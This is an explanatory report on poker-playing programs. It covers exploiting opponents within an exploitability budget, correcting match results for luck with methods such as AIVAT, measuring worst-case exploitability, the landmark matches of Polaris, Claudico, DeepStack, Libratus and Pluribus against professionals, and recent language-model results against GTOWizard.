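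Mixing in a best response won slightly more than keeping to the budget, but was almost 14 times as exploitable. The fixed data-biased response did nearly as well as the new method and stayed within the budget, but nothing guaranteed that it would. In a test on six of the opponents, raising the fixed trust to 0.7 increased the exploitability to 0.248.

Li and Huang measured the trade-off between exploiting an opponent and becoming exploitable, using a perfect model of one of the 24 opponents. A response that placed half trust in the model won 46% as much as a best response and was 6% as exploitable. Against another opponent, almost none of the possible gain was available within the exploitability budget, so no single level of trust suits every opponent.

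The budget matters most against deceptive opponents. Li and Huang built an opponent that shows an obvious habit, then switches to the best response once the program starts to exploit that habit. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand against this opponent, compared with 1.25 for a version without a budget.

But the method is slow to start exploiting an opponent. Confirming that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10% takes about a thousand observations, and 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each group of situations. Among the twelve opponents with small deviations, the method exploited one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, three opponents made mistakes that a best response could exploit for at least 1.3 chips per hand. The method won nothing from them in 800 hands because the situations where they made these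 mistakes came up too rarely.

It also needs a game small enough for the program to calculate exploitability exactly. This takes three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, but nobody can do it for no-limit hold'em.

A program can gain less from opponents who already play well. Li and Huang also tested the method in a small version of Liar's Dice, against twelve opponents trained with Monte Carlo CFR for different lengths of time. A best response could win 0.48 chips per hand from the least trained but only 0.03 from the most trained. Their method won an average of 0.0065 chips per hand more than equilibrium play.

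## How is skill measured when luck decides most hands?

Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands (5 bb/100), according to Provost and colleagues. That is a twentieth of a big blind per hand (50 mbb/hand), while a player can lose 200 big blinds in a single hand of no-limit hold'em. To find out which of two players is better, researchers can have them play enough hands for luck to even out, correct the results for luck, or examine their strategies without a match.

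### How many hands a match needs

Let σ be the standard deviation of the result of one hand. Over n hands, luck typically moves the average by σ/√n, and in 95% of matches it moves the average by less than 1.96 times that amount. An edge of e per hand is larger than this margin once

```
n  >  (1.96 × σ / e)²
```

The standard deviation of the result per hand depends on the form of the game. *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions* (Billings and Kan) gives about 6 big blinds as typical for heads-up limit hold'em. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) measured 13 big blinds in no-limit games with starting stacks of 100 big blinds. For starting stacks of 200, Schmid reports a 95% margin of error of 0.22 big blinds per hand over the 44,852 hands that DeepStack played against professionals, which implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds.

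| Game | Deviation per hand | Hands needed to confirm an edge of 50 mbb/hand |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 6 bb | 55,000 |
| No-limit, 100 big blinds each | 13 bb | 259,000 |
| No-limit, 200 big blinds each | 24 bb | 870,000 |

A person playing 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day would need about a year for the last of these. Even after that many hands, a player whose true edge is 50 mbb/hand has only an even chance of a significant result, because the measured average falls below the true one half the time. An 80% chance takes about twice as many hands.

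Billings and Kan show how misleading a long match can be. They played a program that always calls against one that always raises. Neither ever folds, so the true average is zero. In the first match of 100,000 hands, one program won 26 mbb/hand, and its winnings rose fairly steadily. They became suspicious and used a different random number generator for the second match, in which one program won 30 mbb/hand overall and about 250 over one stretch of 10,000 hands. Neither match's result was statistically significant.

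### Duplicate deals

The simplest correction for luck is to deal the same cards twice, with the players in opposite seats the second time. This works well for programs because researchers can clear a program's memory between the two deals. People would recognise the cards, so organisers use pairs of players. One partner plays a hand against the program, while the other plays the program's side of the same deal in a separate room. The organisers then combine the two results.

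Duplicate deals remove only some of the luck. If a player folds a hand in one room and the partner's opponent plays the same cards to the end in the other, the later cards affect only one of the two results. Each pair of deals also counts as a single measurement. Schmid notes that Claudico played an 80,000-hand match with duplicate deals in 2015, and that its loss of about 90 mbb/hand was still of only borderline statistical significance.

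### Scoring decisions and correcting for cards

Billings and Kan tried to score the players' decisions directly. Their first tool compared each action with the one that would have been best if all the cards had been face up. This is an impossible standard, since it requires a player with the second-best hand to fold whenever the opponent holds the best one.

The DIVAT tool compares the betting in each round of limit hold'em with how two sensible players would bet if each considered only the strength of their own hand. It then adds up the differences in expected winnings.

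In one example, Alfred has the ace and king of clubs, and Betty has the seven and six of hearts. Alfred makes a pair of kings on the flop, but the last card, the river, gives Betty a straight, and Alfred loses 11 big blinds. If Alfred had seen Betty's cards, he should have checked the river and folded to a bet. Under the DIVAT baseline, Alfred bets the river, Betty raises and Alfred calls. They played it that way, so Alfred gets no penalty for the river. Over the whole hand, Alfred's decisions score 1.46 big blinds better than Betty's.

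In the first match between the always-call and always-raise programs, DIVAT reduced the apparent win rate from 26 mbb/hand to 0.9. It also cut the variance by a factor of 5.5, so a match would need less than a fifth as many hands to reach the same precision.

DIVAT relies on a baseline that experts designed for limit hold'em. MIVAT, a more general method from 2009, works with any value function, meaning a rule that estimates how much a player will win from a given situation. It adds a correction for each deal of the cards:

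```
correction =   average estimated value over all cards that could have come
             − estimated value after the card that did come
```

The correction is negative after a lucky card and positive after an unlucky one. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026), value functions learned from earlier hands reduced the standard deviation by up to 62% in heads-up limit hold'em, but only 23% in heads-up no-limit.

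### AIVAT

A program with a mixed strategy chooses its actions at random, which adds luck beyond that of the cards. AIVAT, the method of Burch and colleagues, corrects for these choices in the same way as for cards. It also averages over the private cards the program could have held. The opponent could not see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were, so one recorded hand provides a result for each possible set of private cards.

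```
AIVAT estimate  =  Σ π(z) v(z) / Σ π(z)   +   the sum of all corrections k

k  =  Σ π(h·a) u(h·a) / Σ π(h)   −   Σ π(h·o) u(h·o) / Σ π(h·o)
```

In the first line, z stands for each version of the finished hand that differs only in the program's private cards, and v(z) is what the program wins in that version. The weight π is the probability that comes from the cards and the program's own strategy.

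Each deal of cards and each decision by the program has its own correction, k. The symbol h ranges over the possible versions of the situation at that point, a ranges over the cards or actions that could have followed, o is the one that did, and u is the value function's estimate. The first fraction is the estimated value before that card or action, and the second is the estimate after it.

Suppose the program goes all-in on the turn and the opponent calls, so each has put 100 big blinds in the pot. The program's hand loses only if the last card is a heart. A heart comes, and the program loses 100 big blinds.

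The program could also have had a draw that wins only with a heart. Before the bet, the two hands were equally likely. The program always goes all-in with the strong hand but only one time in three with the draw, so after the bet the strong hand is three times as likely as the draw. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume a 20% chance of a heart with either hand and use an exact value function for the river.

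| | Heart (20%) | Any other card (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Result with the strong hand | −100 | +100 |
| Average over both possible hands | −50 | +50 |
| Correction for the river card | +80 | −20 |
| Total | +30 | +30 |

The value before the river is 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 50 = 30, so the correction after a heart is 30 − (−50) = 80. The total is now the same whichever card comes.

The next correction is for the decision to go all-in, which the program makes two thirds of the time over both hands. Suppose the value function assigns 21 big blinds to going all-in and 6 to checking. The value before the decision was 2/3 × 21 + 1/3 × 6 = 16, so the correction is 16 − 21 = −5 and the estimate falls to 25. Corrections for the earlier cards and bets use the same method.

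The estimate of 25 is still 9 above the value before the decision, because the opponent's call made the situation worth 30 to the program instead of the expected 21. AIVAT does not correct for this because the probability that the opponent would call is unknown.

A poor value function makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. In the table, the correction is +80 in 20% of cases and −20 in the other 80%, which averages zero. Suppose the value function wrongly put the situation at −10 after a heart and +10 after any other card. The corrections would be +16 and −4, which also average zero. The totals would be −34 and +46, and their weighted average would still be 30. Because the corrections average zero, players cannot improve their average score by adapting their play to the method.

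AIVAT needs the complete strategy of at least one player, including what that player would have done with other cards. It also needs a record of the opponent's cards, even for hands that ended with a fold. In a match between a program and a person, only the program can supply the probabilities of its actions, so AIVAT does not remove the luck that comes from the person's choices. If neither strategy is known, AIVAT is the same as MIVAT.

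Burch and colleagues compared the methods on a million hands of no-limit hold'em with stacks of 100 big blinds. The last column applies the formula from the start of this section to their deviations.

| Method | Deviation per hand | Hands needed to confirm an edge of 50 mbb/hand |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 13.0 bb | 259,000 |
| MIVAT | 10.6 bb | 174,000 |
| MIVAT, averaged over private hands | 8.0 bb | 99,000 |
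| AIVAT | 4.0 bb | 25,000 |

The AIVAT paper used a value function from a very small abstraction that did not distinguish between most cards. DeepStack's own value estimates were much better. In DeepStack's match with professionals, AIVAT reduced the 95% margin of error from 220 to 40 mbb/hand, as much as playing 30 times as many hands would have.

The value function also has to suit the players. In Leduc hold'em, the six-card research game, Burch and colleagues took their values from an equilibrium strategy playing itself. When both players used that strategy, knowing one player's probabilities cut the deviation by 99.8%. When the strategy faced an opponent who called or raised at random, the deviation fell by 75%, from 5.8 chips to 1.4. Adding the random player's probabilities raised it to 1.8 chips, presumably because the values fitted that player's situations badly.

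### Choosing the value function after the match

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased requires a value function that does not depend on the hands being scored. In the all-in example, someone who already knows that a heart was dealt could set the value after a heart to −1,000 and the value after any other card to 0. The correction would then be −200 − (−1,000) = +800 big blinds.

Kim and Sandholm applied MIVAT to the 10,000 published hands from Pluribus's match against professionals, because they didn't have Pluribus's probabilities. They used an optimiser to choose the value of every situation in the record. When it minimised the variance, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/hand, although the players' winnings must add up to zero.

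Kim and Sandholm then optimised the test statistic for one player at a time. By changing the value function, they could make every player, including Pluribus, appear to be either a highly significant winner or a highly significant loser. They advise settling on the value function before looking at the evaluation data. They know of no published evaluation that failed to do this, and they stress that Pluribus's original results were correct.

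One proposed estimator gives less weight to hands where its value function is uncertain, which reportedly reduces the number of hands needed by 43%. That figure is relative to an unweighted version of the estimator, which was noisier than counting chips. Compared with counting chips, the weighted version lowered the standard error from 88 to 75 mbb/hand, so it needs about 27% fewer hands. AIVAT had achieved a standard error of 25 mbb/hand with access to Pluribus's strategy.

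### Stopping a match early

An ordinary 95% interval has its stated error rate only if the evaluator decides in advance when to look. Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 players with no real edge and checked each player's interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th. For 61% of the players, the interval excluded zero at some point. An evaluator who stopped there would have announced a false result, typically after about 59 hands.

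A confidence sequence remains valid when an evaluator checks the results repeatedly during a match, but it is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. Li and colleagues' method, AV-AIVAT, calculates a confidence sequence from AIVAT-corrected results, so the evaluator can stop once the range is narrow enough. With their default settings, the range is about 1.55 times as wide as an ordinary interval after 1,000 hands. The value function can keep learning during the match, provided that the version used for each hand has learned only from earlier hands.

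A test of the method used 71,439 hands that 15 configurations of language-model players had played against GTOWizard. To reach a precision of ±1 big blind per hand, uncorrected results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected ones. For ±0.5, corrected results needed a median of about 57 hands, while uncorrected results did not reach that precision in the 4,000 to 5,000 hands available.

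Both sides of this comparison could stop early, so the 74-fold reduction comes from AIVAT, which cut the variance by a median factor of 54. A range of ±1 big blind per hand is also coarse, since it could not reliably distinguish a break-even player from one who folds every hand and loses 0.75 big blinds per hand.

The saving also relies on an approximation that becomes accurate only over many hands. In the simulation with no real edge, this kind of confidence sequence gave a false result for 10.4% of players instead of the intended 5%. An exact version exists, but it requires a proven limit B on the size of any single result, and after t hands its range cannot be narrower than

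```
± 4B × ln(2/0.05) / t
```

With B at 200 big blinds, reaching ±1 takes at least 2,951 hands, no matter how little luck remains in the results. This version reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of only 1.37. The comparison is also not fully exact, because stacks of 200 big blinds limit the uncorrected results but not the corrected ones. Li and colleagues proved a limit for corrected results in Leduc hold'em, but it was 117 chips in a game where a player can lose at most 13.

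Both versions assume that the hands are independent, that neither player changes strategy, and that the evaluator has the probabilities behind every choice it corrects. People who learn during a match change their strategy, which violates the second assumption.

### Measuring the worst case

A win rate, however precise, describes play against one opponent. If the game is small enough, a computer can calculate a strategy's exploitability without playing a match.

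The standard best-response calculation for limit hold'em would take ten years at three billion game states a second. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that finishes in about a day on 72 processors. The program goes through the betting and shared cards as an onlooker would see them and handles all the private hands at each point together, so it looks up the opponent's strategy once where the older method might do so 1,326 times. It also merges deals that differ only in the names of the suits, which makes the game tree 21.5 times smaller, and divides the remaining work into 24,570 independent parts.

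With this method they measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. All figures are in mbb/hand.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (runoff entry) | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (total-winnings entry) | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

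Rockhopper was the top-ranked program, but a perfect opponent could win more than twice as much from it as from either version of Hyperborean. Four programs came within 9 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand) of Rockhopper in direct play. Against a perfect opponent, those four would lose between 135 and 399 mbb/hand, depending on the program.

The calculation also helped test whether finer abstractions make strategies less exploitable. Waugh and colleagues had shown in Leduc hold'em that a finer abstraction can produce a more exploitable strategy. Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping hands in limit hold'em, and larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with all four. But when they ran CFR for long enough on one abstraction, exploitability in the full game began to rise, even though the strategy was still getting closer to equilibrium in the abstract game.

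No-limit hold'em is too large for an exact calculation. In 2017 Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling introduced local best response, the method that DeepStack's developers used to look for weaknesses. Because it assumes no further betting, the tester values a bet of B into a pot of P at

```
f × P  +  (1 − f) × ( w × (P + B)  −  (1 − w) × B )
```

where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the tester's chance of winning after a call. The tester's average winnings are a lower limit on exploitability, because a true best response would win at least as much.

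Schmid gives results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand) for several sets of actions. In the last two columns, the tester always calls in the first two betting rounds.

| Program | Tester may only fold or call | Pot-sized and all-in bets on the turn and river | 56 bet sizes on the turn and river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
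| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full Cards, 100 big blinds each | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

Even a tester that never bets won at least 407 mbb/hand from each of the three competition programs. Full Cards, which does not group hands, beat the tester until the tester could choose from 56 bet sizes, so Full Cards' weakness was probably in how it handled unfamiliar bets.

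### Program against program

For years, the main ranking of poker programs came from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Programs can play millions of hands with duplicate deals, so luck was less of a problem there than in matches with people. A harder problem was that program A can beat B and B can beat C, yet C can beat A.

Billings and Kan say that poker results often form a cycle, in which each player beats one opponent and loses to another. For example, suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, player A throws rock 30% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 30%, while B always throws scissors and C always throws rock. B beats A by an average of 0.1 points a round, and C beats B, but A beats C by an average of 0.1 points a round. Billings and Kan warn that PsOpti4's win over the newer PsOpti6 did not make it the better program.

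The competition's method of choosing a winner affected which program won. In a runoff event, the organisers repeatedly removed the weakest program and re-ranked the rest until one was left. PULPO won the 2010 event for total winnings despite its high exploitability, because its strategy took more from weak opponents.

The competition ended in 2018. Provost and colleagues explain that its strict limits on computing no longer suited programs that calculate during play. Slumbot, the last champion, became available online in 2021 as a public opponent for other programs.

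In 2022 GTOWizard beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands, according to Provost and colleagues, who work for the company that makes GTOWizard. The margin is nearly five times the stated uncertainty, so luck is very unlikely to explain it. But a win over one opponent cannot establish their conclusion that GTOWizard is the strongest program at no-limit hold'em, especially since local best response had already found large weaknesses in an earlier version of Slumbot.

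GTOWizard is now the fixed opponent in its developers' public benchmark. Because GTOWizard doesn't adjust to the player it faces, the benchmark misses mistakes in how often a player makes a given play, such as bluffing. In the earlier river example, where the pot and the bet are both 100 chips and the bettor has a winning hand 40% of the time, a fixed equilibrium opponent calls half of all bets.

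| Bettor's strategy | Average against the fixed equilibrium opponent | Average against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | 60 | 40 |
| Bluff with one losing hand in three | 60 | 60 |
| Always bluff | 60 | 20 |

Bluffs break even against this opponent, so playing more hands or using AIVAT would not reveal that a player bluffs too much or too little. Provost and colleagues suggest adding opponent modelling to the benchmark so that it can also detect such mistakes.

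## Have programs beaten the best human players?

Programs have beaten the best human players at heads-up no-limit hold'em. In 2017 Libratus beat four leading specialists by a margin that is very unlikely to be due to luck. There is also evidence that Pluribus outplayed top humans at six-player tables, but this evidence is weaker and depends on a correction for luck.

The table lists the main matches, and positive numbers mean the program won. The standard errors for Claudico and Libratus are estimated from the published significance levels.

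| Program | Game | Human opponents | Hands | Result (mbb/hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2007 | heads-up limit | 2 professionals | 4,000 | one win, one tie, two losses | – |
| Polaris, 2008 | heads-up limit | 6 professionals | 6,000 | +33 | – |
| Claudico, 2015 | heads-up no-limit | 4 specialists | 80,000 | −92 | about 50 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | heads-up no-limit | 33 professionals | 44,852 | about +490 | 20 |
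| Libratus, 2017 | heads-up no-limit | 4 specialists | 120,000 | +147 | about 40 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | six-player no-limit | 5 at a time, from a pool of 13 | 10,000 | +48 | 25 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | six-player no-limit | 1 at a time, against five copies | 10,000 | +32 | 15 |

### Polaris

In 2007 Phil Laak and Ali Eslami played the program Polaris in separate rooms, with duplicate deals. They shared prize money for each match they won and $2,500 for the draw. A year later in Las Vegas, an improved Polaris won three matches against professionals, lost two and tied one. It finished 195 big blinds ahead.

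Polaris's lead of 33 mbb/hand is too small to show that it was the better player. Luck typically shifts the average result over 6,000 hands of limit hold'em by about 77 mbb/hand, and a lead of 33 would be unremarkable even if the duplicate deals halved that figure. Cepheus later settled the question for limit hold'em without a formal match, because even a perfect opponent would win less than 1 mbb/hand from it.

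### Claudico and the "statistical tie"

Claudico played the first match between a no-limit poker program and top professionals, at a casino in Pittsburgh. Its opponents were Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, whom many players ranked first in the world at heads-up play. Each played 20,000 hands against the program. They each received $10,000 and divided another $60,000 in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the worst performer among them. Together they beat Claudico by 732,713 chips, with a big blind of 100.

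Under the match rules, a result too close to be statistically meaningful would count as a draw. Ganzfried, who helped build Claudico, calls the result a "relatively decisive win for the humans" and reports that it was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Schmid describes it as "on the very edge of the statistical test". Moravčík and colleagues quote a description of it as a "huge margin of victory".

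These descriptions are compatible, since a large margin can still be uncertain. If the test was two-sided, the data fit anything from rough equality to a loss of nearly 200 mbb/hand. The best single estimate is still a loss of 92 mbb/hand, almost twice what a strong professional usually wins, and missing the 95% level is not evidence that the two sides were equal. Claudico was probably the weaker player, so calling the result a "tie" is misleading.

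### DeepStack

According to the University of Alberta's *Poker-playing AI program first to beat pros at no-limit Texas hold 'em* (2017), the International Federation of Poker recruited DeepStack's opponents from 17 countries and asked each to play 3,000 hands within four weeks. Only 11 of the 33 finished. DeepStack beat ten of those 11 by a statistically significant margin.

The eleventh was Martin Sturc, president of the Austrian Pokersport Association, who also lost, but by less. CNN (2017) suggested that Sturc might still be better than the program, but the result gives little support to that idea. If all the players' results varied equally, the margin of error was about 155 mbb/hand even after correction for luck, so DeepStack could have had a substantial edge over Sturc that 3,000 hands were too few to confirm. Sturc also said he changed tactics when he noticed the program adapting its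 game plan, but DeepStack does not adapt to its opponents. It chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that don't depend on who is playing.

DeepStack beat the professionals by 490 mbb/hand over nearly 45,000 hands, which luck cannot explain. The size of the win raises a question about the opposition, since a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, point out that these professionals did not specialise in heads-up no-limit hold'em. Although they built the rival program, their criticism is fair, because the match showed that DeepStack could beat professionals but not how it would do against the best players of this game.

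### Libratus

Libratus played four such specialists in January 2017. Kim and Les had also played in the Claudico match, while Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou were new. Each played about 1,500 hands a day for 20 days, again with duplicate deals. Each player was guaranteed $20,000 of the $200,000 prize pool, and the rest was divided according to how much better each did than the worst of the four. At the start, gamblers offered odds of 4 to 1 against the program.

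Libratus won 1,766,250 chips, or 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). If the hands were independent, luck would produce a result this good in about 2 of every 10,000 matches between equally skilled players. Brown and Sandholm offer that probability only as a guide, because both sides changed their play during the match.

| Player | Chips lost | Loss (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Dong Kim | 85,649 | 29 |
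| Daniel McAulay | 277,657 | 93 |
| Jimmy Chou | 522,857 | 174 |
| Jason Les | 880,087 | 293 |

All four players lost, but their individual results are much less certain than the total. Duplicate deals compare one partner with another, so they do not remove luck from a single player's score. If results varied as much from hand to hand as in DeepStack's match, luck would typically move an average over 30,000 hands by about 140 mbb/hand. Kim may have been nearly as good as Libratus, or he may have been lucky.

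The pay formula may also have affected the score, since a player in last place could gamble without risking the guaranteed $20,000. Les accounted for half of the players' total chip losses, but the other three still lost at a combined rate of 98 mbb/hand.

### Pluribus

Pluribus played in two online experiments. In the first, five professionals at a time played with one copy of the program. They came from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker, including all four of Libratus's opponents. They knew which player was the program but knew one another only by aliases. They shared $50,000 and earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on their results after a correction for luck. Nobody learned these results until the experiment was over, so a player who had fallen behind had no particular reason to take extra risks.

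Pluribus lost chips overall in this experiment. Kim and Sandholm report an uncorrected loss of 70 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 88. The 95% range runs from a loss of 242 to a win of 102, so the chip count is very weak evidence of who played better. AIVAT, the luck correction described in the previous section, changed the estimate to a win of 48 and reduced the standard error to 25. It would have taken about 12 times as many hands to get the same precision from chip counts alone.

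Suspicion is reasonable when a correction turns a loss into a win, but AIVAT is unbiased if the evaluators fix its value estimates in advance, and Kim and Sandholm accept the Pluribus result as correct. There is also a small sign that the researchers did not select favourable data. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned, and Brown and Sandholm (2019) left these out in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, although they would have raised Pluribus's win rate to 51 mbb/hand.

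Outsiders cannot fully check the correction without Pluribus's action probabilities. When Kim and Sandholm corrected only for the cards, they got estimates between −98 and −22 mbb/hand, with standard errors of 75 to 99. Those estimates are too noisy to support or contradict the original finding.

Another weakness, unrelated to AIVAT, is that the significance of Pluribus's win depends on the choice of test. A win of 48 with a standard error of 25 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better (p = 0.028). In a two-sided test, which also allows for Pluribus being worse, it narrowly misses that level (p = 0.056). Claudico's loss was about as many standard errors from zero, so anyone who calls that match a tie should, by the same standard, call this one a tie.

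The second experiment makes the case for Pluribus much stronger. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. Each received $2,000, plus another $2,000 for whichever of them did better. The researchers also had a copy of Pluribus replay every hand from the human's seat, and subtracted its result from the human's to remove more of the luck. Elias lost 40 mbb/hand (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20). Together, their results were significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.014). If Pluribus had no edge in either experiment, luck would produce results this strong across the two only about once in 500 attempts.

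That is good evidence that Pluribus was better than elite professionals as a group, but it does not show that Pluribus was better than every one of them. In the first experiment, the person who played the most hands won 142 mbb/hand after a modest correction, with a standard error of 86. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player cash-game player in the world, later played against five copies of Pluribus. The pseudonymous writer gwern quotes the result in *Pluribus*, a collection of comments on the match. Loeliger lost 5 mbb/hand with a standard error of 10, so either he or Pluribus could have been slightly better.

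### Were the conditions fair?

Twenty days at 1,500 hands a day is a heavy schedule, and Libratus won faster towards the end. It won about 124 mbb/hand over the first 16 days, for a lead of 1,194,402 chips, and roughly 238 mbb/hand over the last four. Fatigue among its opponents could explain the increase, as could the program's overnight repairs, but an increase of this size is also within the normal range of luck. Libratus was already winning comfortably before the final days, and Claudico's opponents had won while playing just as many hands a day.

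Pluribus's opponents played under easier conditions. Brown and Sandholm report that a day's play usually lasted four hours, with a break every two hours and no time limit on decisions. But the professionals often played four tables at once, and the researchers raised the maximum to six at the players' request. Elias and Ferguson played at home whenever they liked.

In the no-limit matches, players started every hand with equal stacks, 200 big blinds in the heads-up matches and 100 in Pluribus's. In ordinary games, stacks grow and shrink from hand to hand. Resetting them lets researchers treat each hand as a separate measurement, and 100 big blinds is the standard starting stack in a cash game. The results therefore apply to cash games at those stack sizes but provide little evidence about tournaments, where survival has a value of its own.

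The objection that the professionals had too little time to study the program is harder to answer, especially for Pluribus. Programs had recently beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but people learned to beat them with experience. Brown and Sandholm suggest that this happened because the programs' training was not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Pluribus has no such guarantee at a six-player table either. Five of the 13 professionals in the first experiment played fewer than 1,600 hands, which is very little time to find a subtle weakness.

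In Pluribus's favour, its results were fairly steady over the 12 days, and Brown said afterwards that the professionals had found no weaknesses and did not expect to find any with more time. They were able to spot such weaknesses, since Elias had noticed that an earlier version bluffed too often, and the researchers revised and retrained it. One commenter on gwern's page reports second-hand that a participant still thought the final version had weaknesses, but the results show no sign that anyone exploited them.

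Libratus's opponents had more time, and they analysed its play together throughout the match, but the program kept changing. It could typically repair its responses to three bet sizes in 24 hours, and it randomly changed its own bet sizes by up to 8% from one hand to the next. Nobody knows how a fixed version would have done after months of study. The researchers kept the code of both programs private because people play these games for money, so outsiders could not test this.

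Programs have played few matches against professionals since 2019. Brown told Scientific American that "we're going to close the books on poker now", because six-player poker had been the final milestone. Matches with professionals are also slow and expensive. In August 2026, Li and colleagues still cited the DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus matches as the landmark comparisons with people.

The evidence that newer programs are strong comes mostly from games against other programs, and it does not show steady progress since Libratus. Libratus beat Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 computer champion, by 63 ± 28 mbb/hand, while ReBeL, a newer program, beat it by 9 mbb/hand. Professionals have also had years to learn from the programs, so a match today might be closer than the one in 2017.

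### What the professionals learned

The most visible lesson was about bet sizes. People usually bet between half the pot and the whole pot. Sandholm and Brown (2017), in *Science AMA Series*, say that Libratus could bet anything from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, and that it used extreme sizes where people never would have. Poker players studied the very large bets after the match and adopted them.

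The earlier river game, with a pot of 100 chips and a winning hand 40% of the time, shows why such bets can pay. If the bettor increases the bet from 100 chips to 1,000, the opponent calls only one time in eleven, but the bettor's average at equilibrium rises from 60 chips to 76.

Large bets also depend on choosing the right hands to bluff with. Claudico sometimes bet about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700, and Polk thought it chose the wrong hands for these bets because it gave too little weight to which strong hands its own cards ruled out for the opponent. Its developers agreed and removed the largest bets partway through the match. Kim later told Ganzfried that, according to the players' analysis, those bets had been making money.

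Pluribus's opponents noticed how often it varied its play. Seth Davies said it used several raise sizes before the flop, which made its range hard to work out. Jimmy Chou said that people "tend to oversimplify the game" to make their strategies easier to remember, and that Pluribus took no such shortcuts. Les, who had faced three of these programs, called it "a much more efficient bluffer than most humans".

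The programs' play agreed with some traditional advice and contradicted some. Many players consider it a mistake to enter a pot by just calling the big blind. Pluribus did this early in training but gradually stopped, except in the small blind, where half the bet is already paid. Claudico, playing heads-up, did it with almost 10% of its hands and seems to have made a profit on them. Players also disapprove of the "donk bet", in which someone who ended one betting round with a call opens the next with a bet. Pluribus made that bet far more often than professionals do.

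## How well do language models play poker?

General language models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude learn from text that includes poker books, forum discussions and solver analysis, but they are not built to play poker. As of June 2026, no language model on GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* had beaten the company's program, but the best models lose far less to it than GPT-4 does.

### Against a near-perfect opponent

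In March 2026, Provost and colleagues published results for language models that had each played 5,000 heads-up no-limit hands against GTOWizard, with stacks of 200 big blinds. A model received its cards, the chip counts and the betting so far as text, and replied with an action and a sentence or two of reasoning. It had no calculator, solver or memory of earlier hands. After AIVAT's correction for luck, GPT-4 lost 136.2 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-5.3, which came out less than three years later, lost 16.

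The table gives some of the results in mbb/hand, with one standard error.

| Player | Result against GTOWizard |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −178 ± 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 ± 64 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | −575 ± 69 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −600 ± 77 |
| Always folds | −646 ± 17 |
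| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 131 |
| Always checks or calls | −2,410 ± 134 |

GPT-4 lost twice as much as a player who folds every hand. Such a player usually loses 750, but loses less here because GTOWizard sometimes folds first. The order of the top three is uncertain, since the gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 is smaller than its standard error. Reasoning before each action made a large and clear difference to GPT-5.4, but the 5,000 hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours to run, or nearly eight minutes a hand.

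On chip counts alone, GPT-5.4 with extra-high reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished ahead of GTOWizard, by 290 and 209 mbb/hand. But with stacks this deep, luck typically moves the average over 5,000 hands by about 340 mbb/hand.

Provost and colleagues write that the models are progressing towards the level of human professionals. Their benchmark includes no human players, so it doesn't measure how close the models are to that level. A strong professional usually wins 50 mbb/hand against other people, so that figure can't be compared with the models' results.

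By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reduced the loss to 132 mbb/hand. Companies have released stronger models since then, so these scores are probably out of date.

### What the models get wrong

Some of the mistakes are misreadings of the cards rather than errors of strategy. In about 2% of hands, GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards were the same suit. For example, it described the ace of hearts and six of spades as suited, and raised partly for that reason. Every model tested made this kind of error, usually before the flop, and then carried it through the rest of the hand. Claude Opus 4.6 once held a full house, fours over threes, and described its hand as king-queen with no pair.

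Misread suits can explain only a small part of GPT-5.3's loss. Each misread hand would have to cost 8 big blinds to account for all 160 mbb/hand, and confusing a suited hand with an unsuited one usually costs much less.

The models also tend to play a given hand the same way every time. In the big blind, GPT-5.3 re-raised only its best hands and called with almost everything else, so a re-raise revealed what it held. Provost and colleagues attribute this to the models looking for the best action with the cards they hold, whereas Pluribus plans for its whole range.

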